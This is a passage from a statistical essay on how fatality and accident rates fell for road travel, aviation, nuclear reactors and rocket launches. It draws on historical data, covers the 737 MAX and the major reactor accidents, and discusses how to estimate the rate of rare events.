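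The gap has also widened recently. Deaths per kilometre in 2024 were nearly a fifth below their 2017–19 average in both Norway and Sweden, according to the Forum's counts of deaths and traffic. The American rate was about 5% above its 2017–19 average. Road deaths in the 35 countries with full data were 1.5% higher in 2024 than in 2014, but without the United States they were 11.8% lower.

South Korea is a better guide to how fast a death rate can fall. Its rate fell from 11.6 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in 2017–19 to 7.3 in 2024, a drop of 37% in about six years. The United States had a rate similar to Korea's starting point around 1991 and took until about 2009 to make the same improvement. Korea could copy road designs, car standards and traffic laws that other countries had already worked out, so the American rate probably fell more slowly partly because the United States had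 fewer examples to copy.

International comparisons also depend on the denominator. *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* (Zipper, 2026) notes that the United States has more than twice as many road deaths per person as the Czech Republic. The two countries have the same rate per distance driven, 7.8 deaths per billion kilometres, because Americans drive so much more. The International Transport Forum considers deaths per distance the best measure of how safe a road network is, at least in theory. But deaths per person better measure how much harm a country's transport system does, and the US rate of 11.6 per 100,000 people is more than seven times Norway's.

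### Why the toll kept rising

Deaths rise whenever driving grows faster than the death rate falls. From 1921 to 1972 the American death rate fell by about 3.3% a year, but driving grew by 6.3% a year, so deaths grew by nearly 3% a year.

The death toll started to fall after 1972 because growth in driving slowed, not because safety improved faster. From 1972 to 2025, driving grew by 1.8% a year, while the death rate fell by about 2.6% a year, somewhat more slowly than before. Driving grew more slowly because most American adults already had a licence by then, and the time a person can spend in a car each day is limited.

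Road deaths rose over the full century because driving grew faster than the death rate fell. Americans drove 105 billion vehicle-miles in 1924 and 3.3 trillion in 2024, about 31 times as many, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026). The death rate per mile fell by 93%, but more than twice as many people died on the roads in 2024 as in 1924. At the 1921 rate, about 800,000 people would have died over the miles driven in 2025, though Americans would surely have driven less if driving had stayed that dangerous.

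Yearly counts add up to about 4.05 million American road deaths from 1900 to 2024. About 87% of them occurred in 1938 or later, when the death rate per mile was already less than half its 1921 level.

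## Aircraft from the first flights to modern airlines

Flying started out far more dangerous than driving, and its death rate fell much further. The first person to die in a powered airplane crash was Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, Orville Wright's passenger at a US Army demonstration on September 17, 1908. A propeller blade snapped and the plane fell from about 75 feet, according to Wright State University Libraries' *Selfridge crash described in new acquisition* (2015).

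Dominion's *Figures of Flight* (1914), a telegram from Paris, gives yearly estimates by a Roger de Pagniat. The last column divides his miles by his deaths:

| Year | Pilots | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1909 | 50 | 27,500 | 3 | 9,200 |
| 1910 | 500 | 600,000 | 20 | 30,000 |
| 1911 | 4,500 | 2.3 million | 78 | 30,000 |
| 1912 | 5,800 | about 12.5 million | 140 | about 90,000 |

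On these figures, the death rate per mile fell by about 99% in four years, though the starting rate is based on a single death. Even in 1912 it was about 25 times the published rate for American cars in 1910. A pilot's risk of death rose from one in 58 in 1911 to one in 41 in 1912, because the average pilot flew four times as far.

The death counts are unreliable. *Aerial Navigation*, another newspaper's copy of the same telegram, seems to give 29 deaths for 1910 instead of 20. *Dangers of Aviation* reported the French Aero Club's complaint that people exaggerated the dangers. The club put the French rate for 1911 at one death per 62,000 miles, half of Pagniat's rate. According to Smithsonian magazine, European publications also often reported that well-known American pilots had died when they were still alive.

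### Air mail and the first airlines

Deaths in the US air mail are better documented, with a name and a cause for nearly every one. Roughly 230 pilots flew for the Post Office between 1918 and 1927, and 32 of them, about one in seven, died in crashes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America*. The article also reports that six pilots died in the first week, which must be wrong, because the first death listed by Air Mail Pioneers came in December 1918, seven months after the service began. Their list has 43 deaths, including mechanics and other staff. Ten of the 43 deaths happened in fog, snow, rain or other poor visibility.

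The air mail service lost 17 people in the year to July 1921. It lost none in the following year, when its planes flew 1.75 million miles, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Air Mail Service* (1922). *Air mail completes year without a single fatality* (1922) reported that officials attributed the improvement to pilots getting to know their routes. That may be part of the explanation, but seven of the 17 had died in three crashes of one type of plane, the JL, which does not appear again on the list of deaths. Luck probably helped too, since six more people died in 1923.

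Early airlines quickly became safer. British civil aircraft flew 357,000 miles per accident causing death or injury between August 1919 and December 1924, and 1,279,000 miles in 1925–29, according to Air Ministry figures in Evening Post's *One Accident* (1930). The rate of these accidents per mile therefore halved about every three years.

Scheduled US airlines carried 173,405 passengers, apparently in 1929, and 18 of them died, a rate of 10.38 per 100,000. The Manawatu Standard's *Aeroplane Flying* (1931) quotes a review by a New York stockbroker, who compared this rate with 20.9 per 100,000 for car accidents and concluded that flying was safer. The car figure looks like annual deaths per 100,000 people. If so, the stockbroker compared the risk of one flight with the risk of a whole year on the roads.

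The decline was not smooth. TIME (1940) gives the passenger-miles that US airlines flew for each passenger death:

| Year | Passenger-miles per death |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 22 million |
| 1934 | 11 million |
| 1935 | 21 million |
| 1936 | 10 million |
| 1937 | 12 million |
| 1938 | 22 million |
| 1939 | 82 million |

The death rate in 1936 was more than twice that of 1933, and it did not return to the 1933 level until 1938. An observer at the end of 1937 could reasonably have thought that progress had stopped. The sharp improvement in 1939 is also an unreliable sign of the trend, because only nine passengers died that year, in two crashes.

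After the Second World War the rate fell again. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1956) gives 2.3 passenger deaths per million passenger-hours on scheduled US airlines in 1948–51 and 1.1 in 1952–55. The rate for other countries' airlines also fell by about half, from 7.8 to 4.0, but remained much higher than the US rate. The US rate was 0.2 in 1954 and rose to 1.7 in 1955, partly because of a bomb on one plane. The committee had already suggested that the 1954 rate was a fluctuation, and the 1955 rate supported this.

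### The jet age as a second start

Jet airliners brought a new round of high accident rates. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing figures showing that commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. The rate fell at least sevenfold in ten years, so it halved in less than four years on average. There were few jet flights in 1959, so a handful of crashes could raise the rate a lot, but the fall is too large to be only noise.

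The fatal accident rate for all US airlines, including their propeller planes, also fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and eight in 1970, while the miles they flew more than doubled, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. Fatal accidents per mile halved about every four years in that decade, and about every ten years between 1970 and 2006–10. Both figures overstate the improvement in safety because flights became longer and faster, which lowers any rate per mile.

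Some early jet accidents happened on flights without passengers. Boeing counts 42 fatal accidents since 1959 on test, ferry, positioning, training and demonstration flights, with none in 2016–25. Simulators probably explain much of the improvement, because crews can now practise an engine failure at takeoff without leaving the ground.

### The risk per boarding since 1968

The best long series on passenger risk comes from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* They combined data from the Flight Safety Foundation, the World Bank and IATA, and divided passenger deaths worldwide by the number of boardings. Their count covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News gives the results:

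| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk halved about every nine years between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The decline did not slow in the last period, but it appears to because that period's midpoint is only seven and a half years after the previous period's.

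A steady percentage decline over half a century is surprising, because progress should slow once the easiest problems are fixed. The largest gain of any decade in the series came in 2008–17, although FlightGlobal said in an undated comment that improvement had stopped in 2003.

The risk of dying on a flight varies widely between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the second includes Brazil, India and Turkey. In both, the risk in 2018–22 was about one death per 80 million boardings. In the third group, all other countries, it was 36.5 times as high as in the first, or roughly one death per 2.2 million boardings. That is a little worse than the world average for 1998–2007, so these countries are about two decades behind the world average.

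Even the figure for the safer countries depends heavily on single events. The first two groups had 153 passenger deaths in those five years, and 123 of them were in one China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, the risk would have been about one in 400 million.

Accident rates do not count harms such as disease spread on flights. Barnett and Reig Torra excluded Covid-19 deaths from the series, but they estimate that infections on planes led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people who had not flown themselves.

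Newer figures are mixed, partly because the organisations count 2025 differently. Boeing's fatal accident rate per departure fell by 60% between 2006–15 and 2016–25, a halving time of less than eight years. IATA counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, a halving time of about 13 years. IATA includes turboprops, whose overall accident rate is nearly four times that of jets. Boeing omits Air India 171. Adding it would barely change the accident rate, since fatal accidents in 2016–25 would rise from 31 to 32, but it would raise deaths on board by more than a fifth.

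Learmount (2026), in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, counts 420 deaths in 2025, compared with an annual average of 276 over the past decade, although the number of fatal accidents was slightly below average. Airlines carried more than five billion passengers that year, so about one person died per 12 million boardings, a slightly worse rate than in 2018–22. More than half of the deaths came from the crash of Air India 171.

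Accident rates also still differ by region. IATA's average for 2021–25 is 9.37 accidents per million flights for African airlines and 0.18 for North Asian airlines.

### Safer designs

Part of the decline comes from replacing old planes with new types. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology and averages fatal accidents over ten years:

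| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 | 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 | 2025 |

With fly-by-wire, a computer passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can block those that would stall or overstress the plane. Airbus reports 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight in the fourth generation than in the third. Controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working plane into the ground, fell by 87% between the second generation and the third.

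These comparisons probably exaggerate what design achieved. The figures for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when pilot training, weather forecasts and air traffic control were also worse. Comparing the third and fourth generations over the same ten years removes that problem, and the newer planes were still more than three times safer. But part of that gap may exist because older planes end up with cargo carriers and poorer airlines. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its planes made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

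New aircraft types seem to start with much lower accident rates than they used to. In Boeing's data, types now out of service, mostly early jets, had 3.04 hull losses with fatalities per million departures over their whole time in service. The rate for the A320neo, which entered service in 2016, is 0.04, and that covers its early years, the period when the first jets did worst. The A220 and the A330neo have had no fatal hull losses. Engineers designing a new jet already have the fixes for faults that killed people on earlier ones.

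### How the industry learns from a crash

One American accident illustrates the routine that produces those fixes. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington Dulles in cloud when the controller cleared it for the approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately, but the controller expected them to keep clear of the high ground themselves. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

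Independent investigators take charge after such a crash, so that the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator don't judge themselves. They recover the flight recorders and the wreckage and try to find every cause, including confusing procedures. Under international rules, they investigate to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts, which makes people more willing to talk to them.

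The investigators then publish their findings so that every airline can learn from the crash. But more than a third of recent accidents have no final report that meets the international rules. IATA has begun collecting the safety recommendations from published reports in one database.

Publication changes little unless somebody has to act on it. A regulator can order a modification and ground any plane that lacks it. Because planes of one type are nearly identical, a single order can remove a fault from the whole fleet. After Flight 514, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) clarified what an approach clearance means. It also required airliners to carry a device that measures the height above the ground and sounds an alarm when the plane is approaching the ground too fast. Later versions compare the plane's position with a stored map of the terrain, so they can warn of a mountain ahead.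 Airbus credits these and better navigation displays for most of the fall in crashes into terrain.

Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines flight had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a nationwide confidential reporting system. Pilots and controllers describe their near misses, NASA removes the names, and the FAA usually waives penalties for honest mistakes. According to Werfelman, the Flight Safety Foundation had already set up a similar international system. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they can expose a hazard before it kills anyone, although how well minor incidents predict fatal ones is disputed.

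Finally, airlines have crews rehearse the failure in a simulator until they respond correctly. Since the 1980s, airlines have also trained crews in crew resource management, which teaches junior pilots to challenge a captain who is making a mistake and captains to listen.

It is hard to say how much each step contributed. Barnett and Reig Torra measured the decline but did not test explanations, though Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of regulators and investigators all helped.

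### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 has flown in four main versions since the 1960s, which makes it a useful test of whether new designs are safer. Boeing's lifetime rates fell by about two thirds with each new version until the last:

| Version | Hull losses with fatalities | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
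| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

The MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when this angle became too high. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle sensors and could activate repeatedly, and the pilots' manual did not explain it.

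Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. The plane had the same problem on its previous flight. That crew cut power to the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, but they left important details out of their fault report, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of the procedure for such a failure, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

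The MAX's two crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Boeing's figures imply about 7.4 million departures, and a standard 95% interval for two events runs from about 0.03 to 1.0 per million departures, which includes the rate of every other version in the table. The lifetime average of 0.27 also understates the early risk, because both crashes happened within two years of the first passenger flight and most of the departures came after the plane returned to service. Before the grounding, the rate was several times higher and probably closer to that of the first jets.

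The reversal hardly shows in the world figures. According to Barnett, accidents on scheduled flights killed seven of four billion passengers in 2017, and Lion Air 610 alone killed 189 people the next year. Even with both MAX crashes included, though, 2018–22 was the safest period in Barnett and Reig Torra's series. The MAX had no further fatal hull loss through 2025.

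## Nuclear reactors from the first prototypes to Fukushima

Nuclear power has had far fewer major accidents than aviation, so its accident rate is much harder to measure. Airliners have crashed often enough for researchers to track the risk from decade to decade. Power reactors have had only three, four or eight core melts since the 1950s, depending on the definitions used.

A reactor's core holds the uranium fuel. It melts if it produces more heat than the coolant can carry away, either because the chain reaction surges or because cooling fails. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off "decay heat", which is enough to melt the core days later if nobody cools it.

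Five experimental and early reactors had well-known accidents that damaged the core:

| Year | Reactor | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River, Canada | Operators made mistakes, some shutdown rods did not drop fully, and the power surged while some fuel had reduced cooling |
| 1955 | EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho | During a test without coolant flow, an operator used the slow shutdown instead of the fast one. The fuel rods bent inward as they heated, which raised the power further |
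| 1961 | SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho | During maintenance, someone pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The surge killed all three men present |
| 1966 | Fermi 1, a demonstration reactor near Detroit | A loose metal plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant to part of the core |
| 1969 | Lucens, an experimental reactor in a Swiss cavern | Moisture corroded the metal around the fuel, the debris blocked the coolant, and the fuel overheated |

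The first of three later accidents at full-sized power stations began on March 28, 1979, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held in nearly all the radioactivity.

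On April 26, 1986, the crew at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine ran an electrical test at low power with safety systems switched off and most control rods withdrawn. In this reactor design, the chain reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam, and the graphite tips of the control rods briefly sped it up further as they went in. When the crew pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and explosions tore open the reactor, which had no full containment building.

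On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the reactors shut down as intended. The tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators, according to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014). Without working cooling, decay heat melted three cores.

The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each had a forerunner, according to *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018). In 1977 a valve like the one at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 1975 a reactor of the Chernobyl type near Leningrad lost coolant in one fuel channel and released radiation for a month. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and knocked out power supplies and safety equipment. France then improved its flood protection.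 Reporting rules still let utilities withhold thousands of minor events, which makes it harder for plants to learn from each other's near misses.

### Four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, estimated the rate of core melts from the historical record. They counted four at power reactors by the end of 2011: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima (as one accident) and a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. Power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by then, or about 3,700 per core melt.

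Four events could easily have been two or seven by luck. To allow for this, Rose and Sweeting used the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. If the expected number of accidents is λ, the probability of seeing exactly x is

P(x) = e^(−λ)·λ^x / x!

Their 95% confidence interval for λ, based on four accidents, runs from 1.09 to 10.24. If λ were 1.09, four or more accidents would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were 10.24, four or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 14,766 by each end gives a range from one core melt in 13,548 reactor-years to one in 1,442, a difference of more than a factor of nine.

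The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the most famous earlier prediction, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the expected number of core melts in 14,766 reactor-years would be 0.74, and the chance of four or more would be about 0.7%.

The study was about American reactors, but the four accidents include accidents at a Soviet-designed reactor and a British gas-cooled one, so they don't directly test its prediction. American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, with one core melt by Rose and Sweeting's count. At the predicted rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would have been 17%, so the American record alone is too short to refute the study.

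The international guideline for existing plants is a less ambitious prediction, at most one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. It does better, since this rate lies inside Rose and Sweeting's interval. However, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) notes that the rate implies about one accident to date, compared with an actual three to five.

### Which accidents count

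The fourth accident, near Dumfries, was at the Chapelcross plant and melted only a small part of the fuel. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues leave out such small melts. Raju includes them and counts eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The eight are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Raju lists Greifswald as a partial meltdown, while Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues write that the fuel there overheated but did not melt. Rose and Sweeting seem inconsistent, since they include Chapelcross but not the similar accidents at Saint-Laurent.

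The table applies the same Poisson method to different counts, using 14,766 reactor-years each time:

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 4,900 | 1,700 to 23,900 |
| The same plus Chapelcross (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 3,700 | 1,400 to 13,500 |
| The four, with Fukushima as three | 6 | 2,500 | 1,100 to 6,700 |
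| The four plus the five early reactors | 9 | 1,600 | 860 to 3,600 |
| Both changes | 11 | 1,300 | 750 to 2,700 |

The verdict on the Reactor Safety Study depends on whether one small, little-known accident at Chapelcross in Scotland is counted. Without it, the study's estimate of one in 20,000 falls back inside the interval.

Raju calls it incorrect to count Fukushima once, because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. Counting three is right for estimating how often a reactor melts down. But the three meltdowns had a common cause, and the Poisson formula assumes independent events, so the intervals are too narrow when Fukushima counts as three. Counting Fukushima once is better for estimating how often nuclear disasters happen.

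Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues consider it "improper and misleading" to include experimental reactors. These were small, and three of the five (NRX, EBR-I and SL-1) were not commercial power reactors, so the denominator omits their running time. The rates in the last two rows of the table are therefore too high. But leaving out the prototypes removes most of the early record. By 1961, power reactors had run for only about 43 reactor-years, and three other reactors had already suffered core damage.

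In January 2026 the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reported a total of 20,551 reactor-years of operation, with 415 reactors running. No power reactor has had a core melt since Fukushima, so Rose and Sweeting's count of four now gives a rate of one core melt in about 5,100 reactor-years, with an interval from one in 2,000 to one in 18,900. This is only weak evidence that reactors became safer, because at the old rate of one in 3,700 there would have been about a 21% chance of no core melt in the roughly 5,800 reactor-years added since 2011.

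### Did reactors get safer with experience?

Four core melts are too few to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at lesser accidents and incidents. They had to rely on public lists because the IAEA makes its members' reports available for only 12 months.

The first list, from the Guardian newspaper, has 16 events at power stations rated 2 or higher on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), the official severity scale, which runs up to 7. The cumulative rate starts at about 0.05 per reactor-year after an accident in 1957 and drops to about 0.001 by 500 reactor-years. The early drop means little, because it comes from one accident followed by 19 years without another on the list. After the drop, the rate is roughly flat.

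To test for learning, Rose and Sweeting fitted a rate proportional to e^(−βN), where N is cumulative reactor-years and a positive β means learning. Their best estimate implies that the rate fell from 0.0012 to 0.0009 over the whole period, but the fall is far from statistically significant (p = 0.78). Given their standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a sixfold fall to a nearly fourfold rise. The Guardian list is therefore too short to show whether reactors improved.

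The second list, from the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, has 99 accidents that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. Rose and Sweeting excluded five that were unrelated to power generation. On this list, the accident rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, and the later part of the decline is statistically significant (p = 0.029). A fall of this size is well within the range consistent with the Guardian list, so the two results do not conflict.

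Even this decline is slow. The rate halved about every 36 years, while the risk of dying on a flight has halved every nine years since 1968. Experience grew more than 150-fold while the rate fell by a factor of 2.5, which gives a learning exponent of about 0.18, meaning that each doubling of experience cut the rate by about 12%. This may be because reactors last so long that better designs enter the fleet slowly, and old plants depend on modifications and training to become safer. The mean age of reactors was 33 years in August 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

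Early under-reporting may also hide some of the improvement. Sovacool's list includes 54 accidents in the United States, where the accident rate was about four times that of other countries. Rose and Sweeting can't tell whether American reactors were worse or American reporting was better. Core melts are only about 15 times rarer than all accidents on the list, which suggests that many smaller accidents are missing. American plants sent their regulator more than 6,600 event reports between 1990 and 1992.

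### Fewer costly accidents, but a heavy tail

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette measured severity in dollars in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). The costs include property damage, clean-up, evacuation and lost output, plus $6 million for each death. Their data set has 216 events, according to their companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016).

The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s onwards and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. It then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or slightly more than one a year worldwide. The median cost also fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island. But the largest accidents got worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the 173 other events in the cost comparison combined.

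They describe the later costs with a Pareto distribution, a standard model of a heavy tail. The probability that an accident costs more than x is

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α)

where u is the smallest cost considered, here $20 million, and α is between 0.5 and 0.6. At α = 0.55, accidents above a given cost are only about 3.5 times as common as accidents above ten times that cost. The few very large accidents therefore account for most of the total. When α is below 1, the average cost is mathematically infinite unless one assumes a maximum. In an earlier version of the study, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) put the average loss at about $1.5 billion a year if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and at $5.5 billion if an accident ten times as costly can.

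Whether the tail became heavier around 1980 is less clear. The earlier version found a significant difference between accidents before and after that year, but the test compared the whole distributions, including the large change in the median. Reactors had also run for only about 2,000 reactor-years by 1980. Even if disasters like Chernobyl and Fukushima had always occurred at their later average rate, the chance of seeing none by then would have been about three in four, so the same risk may have existed before 1980.

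The "dragon kings" in the title are events even larger than a heavy tail would predict, perhaps because an accident runs out of control beyond some point. The 2015 version found such a group in the data on radiation releases, but the group has only four events, and the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.04).

The forecast also changed between versions of the study. The published version gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, while the 2015 version, based on 174 events, gave 50 years. According to the University of Sussex, Wheatley thought that the reforms after earlier disasters had brought some improvement, but that removing the extreme risk would probably require enormous changes to existing reactors.

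Cost is a debatable measure of safety. In the 2015 ranking, which the campaign group Beyond Nuclear reproduces, a 1995 leak of sodium coolant at Tsuruga in Japan ranks above Three Mile Island, with a cost of $15.5 billion compared with $11 billion. The leak released no radiation. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues give other examples. An earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007 cost at least $12.6 billion, mostly in lost output, although the event rated 0 on the INES scale. At Tokaimura in 1999, radiation killed two workers, and the cost was at most $300 million.

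Cost estimates also depend on what researchers include. The 2018 database puts the cost of Three Mile Island at $110–225 billion, ten to twenty times the earlier figure, because it includes safety changes at other reactors. Some of the spending on those changes was arguably worthwhile. *Economics Nuclear accidents and Resilient societies* attributes the disagreement over accident costs to differences in which costs researchers include, how they predict radiation damage, and how they value losses that have no market price.

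INES is a poor substitute because a near miss can score at most 3, even if the plant had a 10% chance of a level 7 disaster. Wheatley and Sornette, who worked on both studies, describe the 2018 database as much better than the older cost data. It has about 900 events, and official sources support more than 90% of them. Its costs are still heavy-tailed. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for about 80% of the total cost of 870 civilian events, even though that total leaves out the cost of Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power.

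### Should anyone trust predicted risks instead?

Engineers predict accident rates with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the chains of failures that could damage the core, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the estimates. In 1966 General Electric used a very simple version, which assumed that each of three major safety systems would fail once in 100 years and multiplied the three probabilities to get a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year.

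Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures is valid only if the failures are independent. Raju illustrates this with Fukushima's 13 generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion. A single tsunami disabled 12 of them. Modern assessments include common causes of failure, but nobody can prove that the list is complete. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that 30% of the non-negligible near misses at American reactors between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the plants' own assessments.

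The French company Areva predicted one core-damage accident in about 1.4 million reactor-years for its new reactor design, the EPR. Given eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, Raju puts the probability that the true rate is this low at about 5 in 10^24. Allowing safety to improve exponentially with experience raises that probability only to 3 in 10^16.

This argument is convincing about the average reactor of the past, but much less so about the EPR. Raju assumes that safety improved by a factor of at most 50 over the whole period. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the historical average, so the assumption nearly rules it out before any data are considered. The test also doesn't allow for a new design that is suddenly much safer, as new jets were. Raju also questions whether suppliers believed their own numbers. By those numbers, insuring a reactor up to India's liability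 limit would cost only about 2,500 rupees a year, yet the suppliers refused to accept liability.

Defenders of risk assessment also have a reasonable case. A count of four accidents groups a Soviet reactor of 1986 with a new Western one, although operators have changed their plants in response to each disaster. A world average also doesn't show the differences between individual plants, whose predicted risks vary by a factor of up to 100. Assessments can draw on plentiful data about pumps and valves. Specialists reply that many of the mistaken predictions covered only normal operation or faults inside the plant, so the method was incomplete but not wrong.

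In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) combined a large set of near misses with risk models and found that external factors account for 95% of the risk. An assessment that leaves these factors out could underestimate the risk by a factor of 20. They also estimate that designs focused on external factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

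The historical accident count seems the better guide to the safety of the present fleet as a whole, even with its wide uncertainty interval. Predictions are more useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, and they are almost the only evidence available for new reactors. But a predicted accident rate hundreds of times below the historical one needs much more support than a calculation by the company selling the reactor.

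### Deaths per unit of energy

Core melts have been more common than the Reactor Safety Study predicted, but nuclear power has killed few people for the energy it produces. The UN-backed Chernobyl Forum projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation. Officials in Fukushima prefecture attribute about 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, mostly from the strain of evacuation. The national totals in Rose and Sweeting's paper add up to about 77,500 terawatt-hours generated by reactors by the end of 2015. The two disasters therefore account for about 0.08 deaths per terawatt-hour.

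Coal power in Europe is commonly estimated to cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution. Some estimates of Chernobyl's death toll are much higher than the Forum's, but even ten times as many deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima would leave nuclear power about 30 times safer than coal. Reactors supplied 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association. At the European rate, generating that much electricity from coal would kill about 67,000 people a year.

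## Rockets and crewed spaceflight

Orbital rockets have failed hundreds of times since 1957, so their failure rate is much easier to measure than that of nuclear reactors. *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) defines a launch failure as an unsuccessful attempt to place a payload into its intended orbit. Most launches are uncrewed, so a failure usually destroys a satellite without killing anyone.

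The failure figures in the table count the entries in Orbital Radar's *Failed Orbital Launches*, which include a few rockets that exploded on the pad. The launch figures from 1971 onwards come from Outrocket's *Rocket launch log*. Its totals for the 1950s and 1960s seem to include flights that weren't meant to reach orbit, so the first two launch figures are estimates from other counts.

| Years | Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
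|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–60 | about 90 | 52 | 58% |
| 1961–70 | about 1,050 | 150 | 14% |
| 1971–80 | 1,243 | 71 | 5.7% |
| 1981–90 | 1,210 | 52 | 4.3% |
| 1991–2000 | 856 | 53 | 6.2% |
| 2001–10 | 664 | 34 | 5.1% |
| 2011–20 | 955 | 49 | 5.1% |
| 2021–26 | 1,476 | 56 | 3.8% |

The failure rate halved about every five years between the late 1950s and the 1970s. Since then it has barely fallen, at a rate that would halve it in roughly 80 years. Early progress was fast partly because the initial rate was so high. By Chang's count, 101 of the 164 American failures up to 1999 happened in the first ten years.

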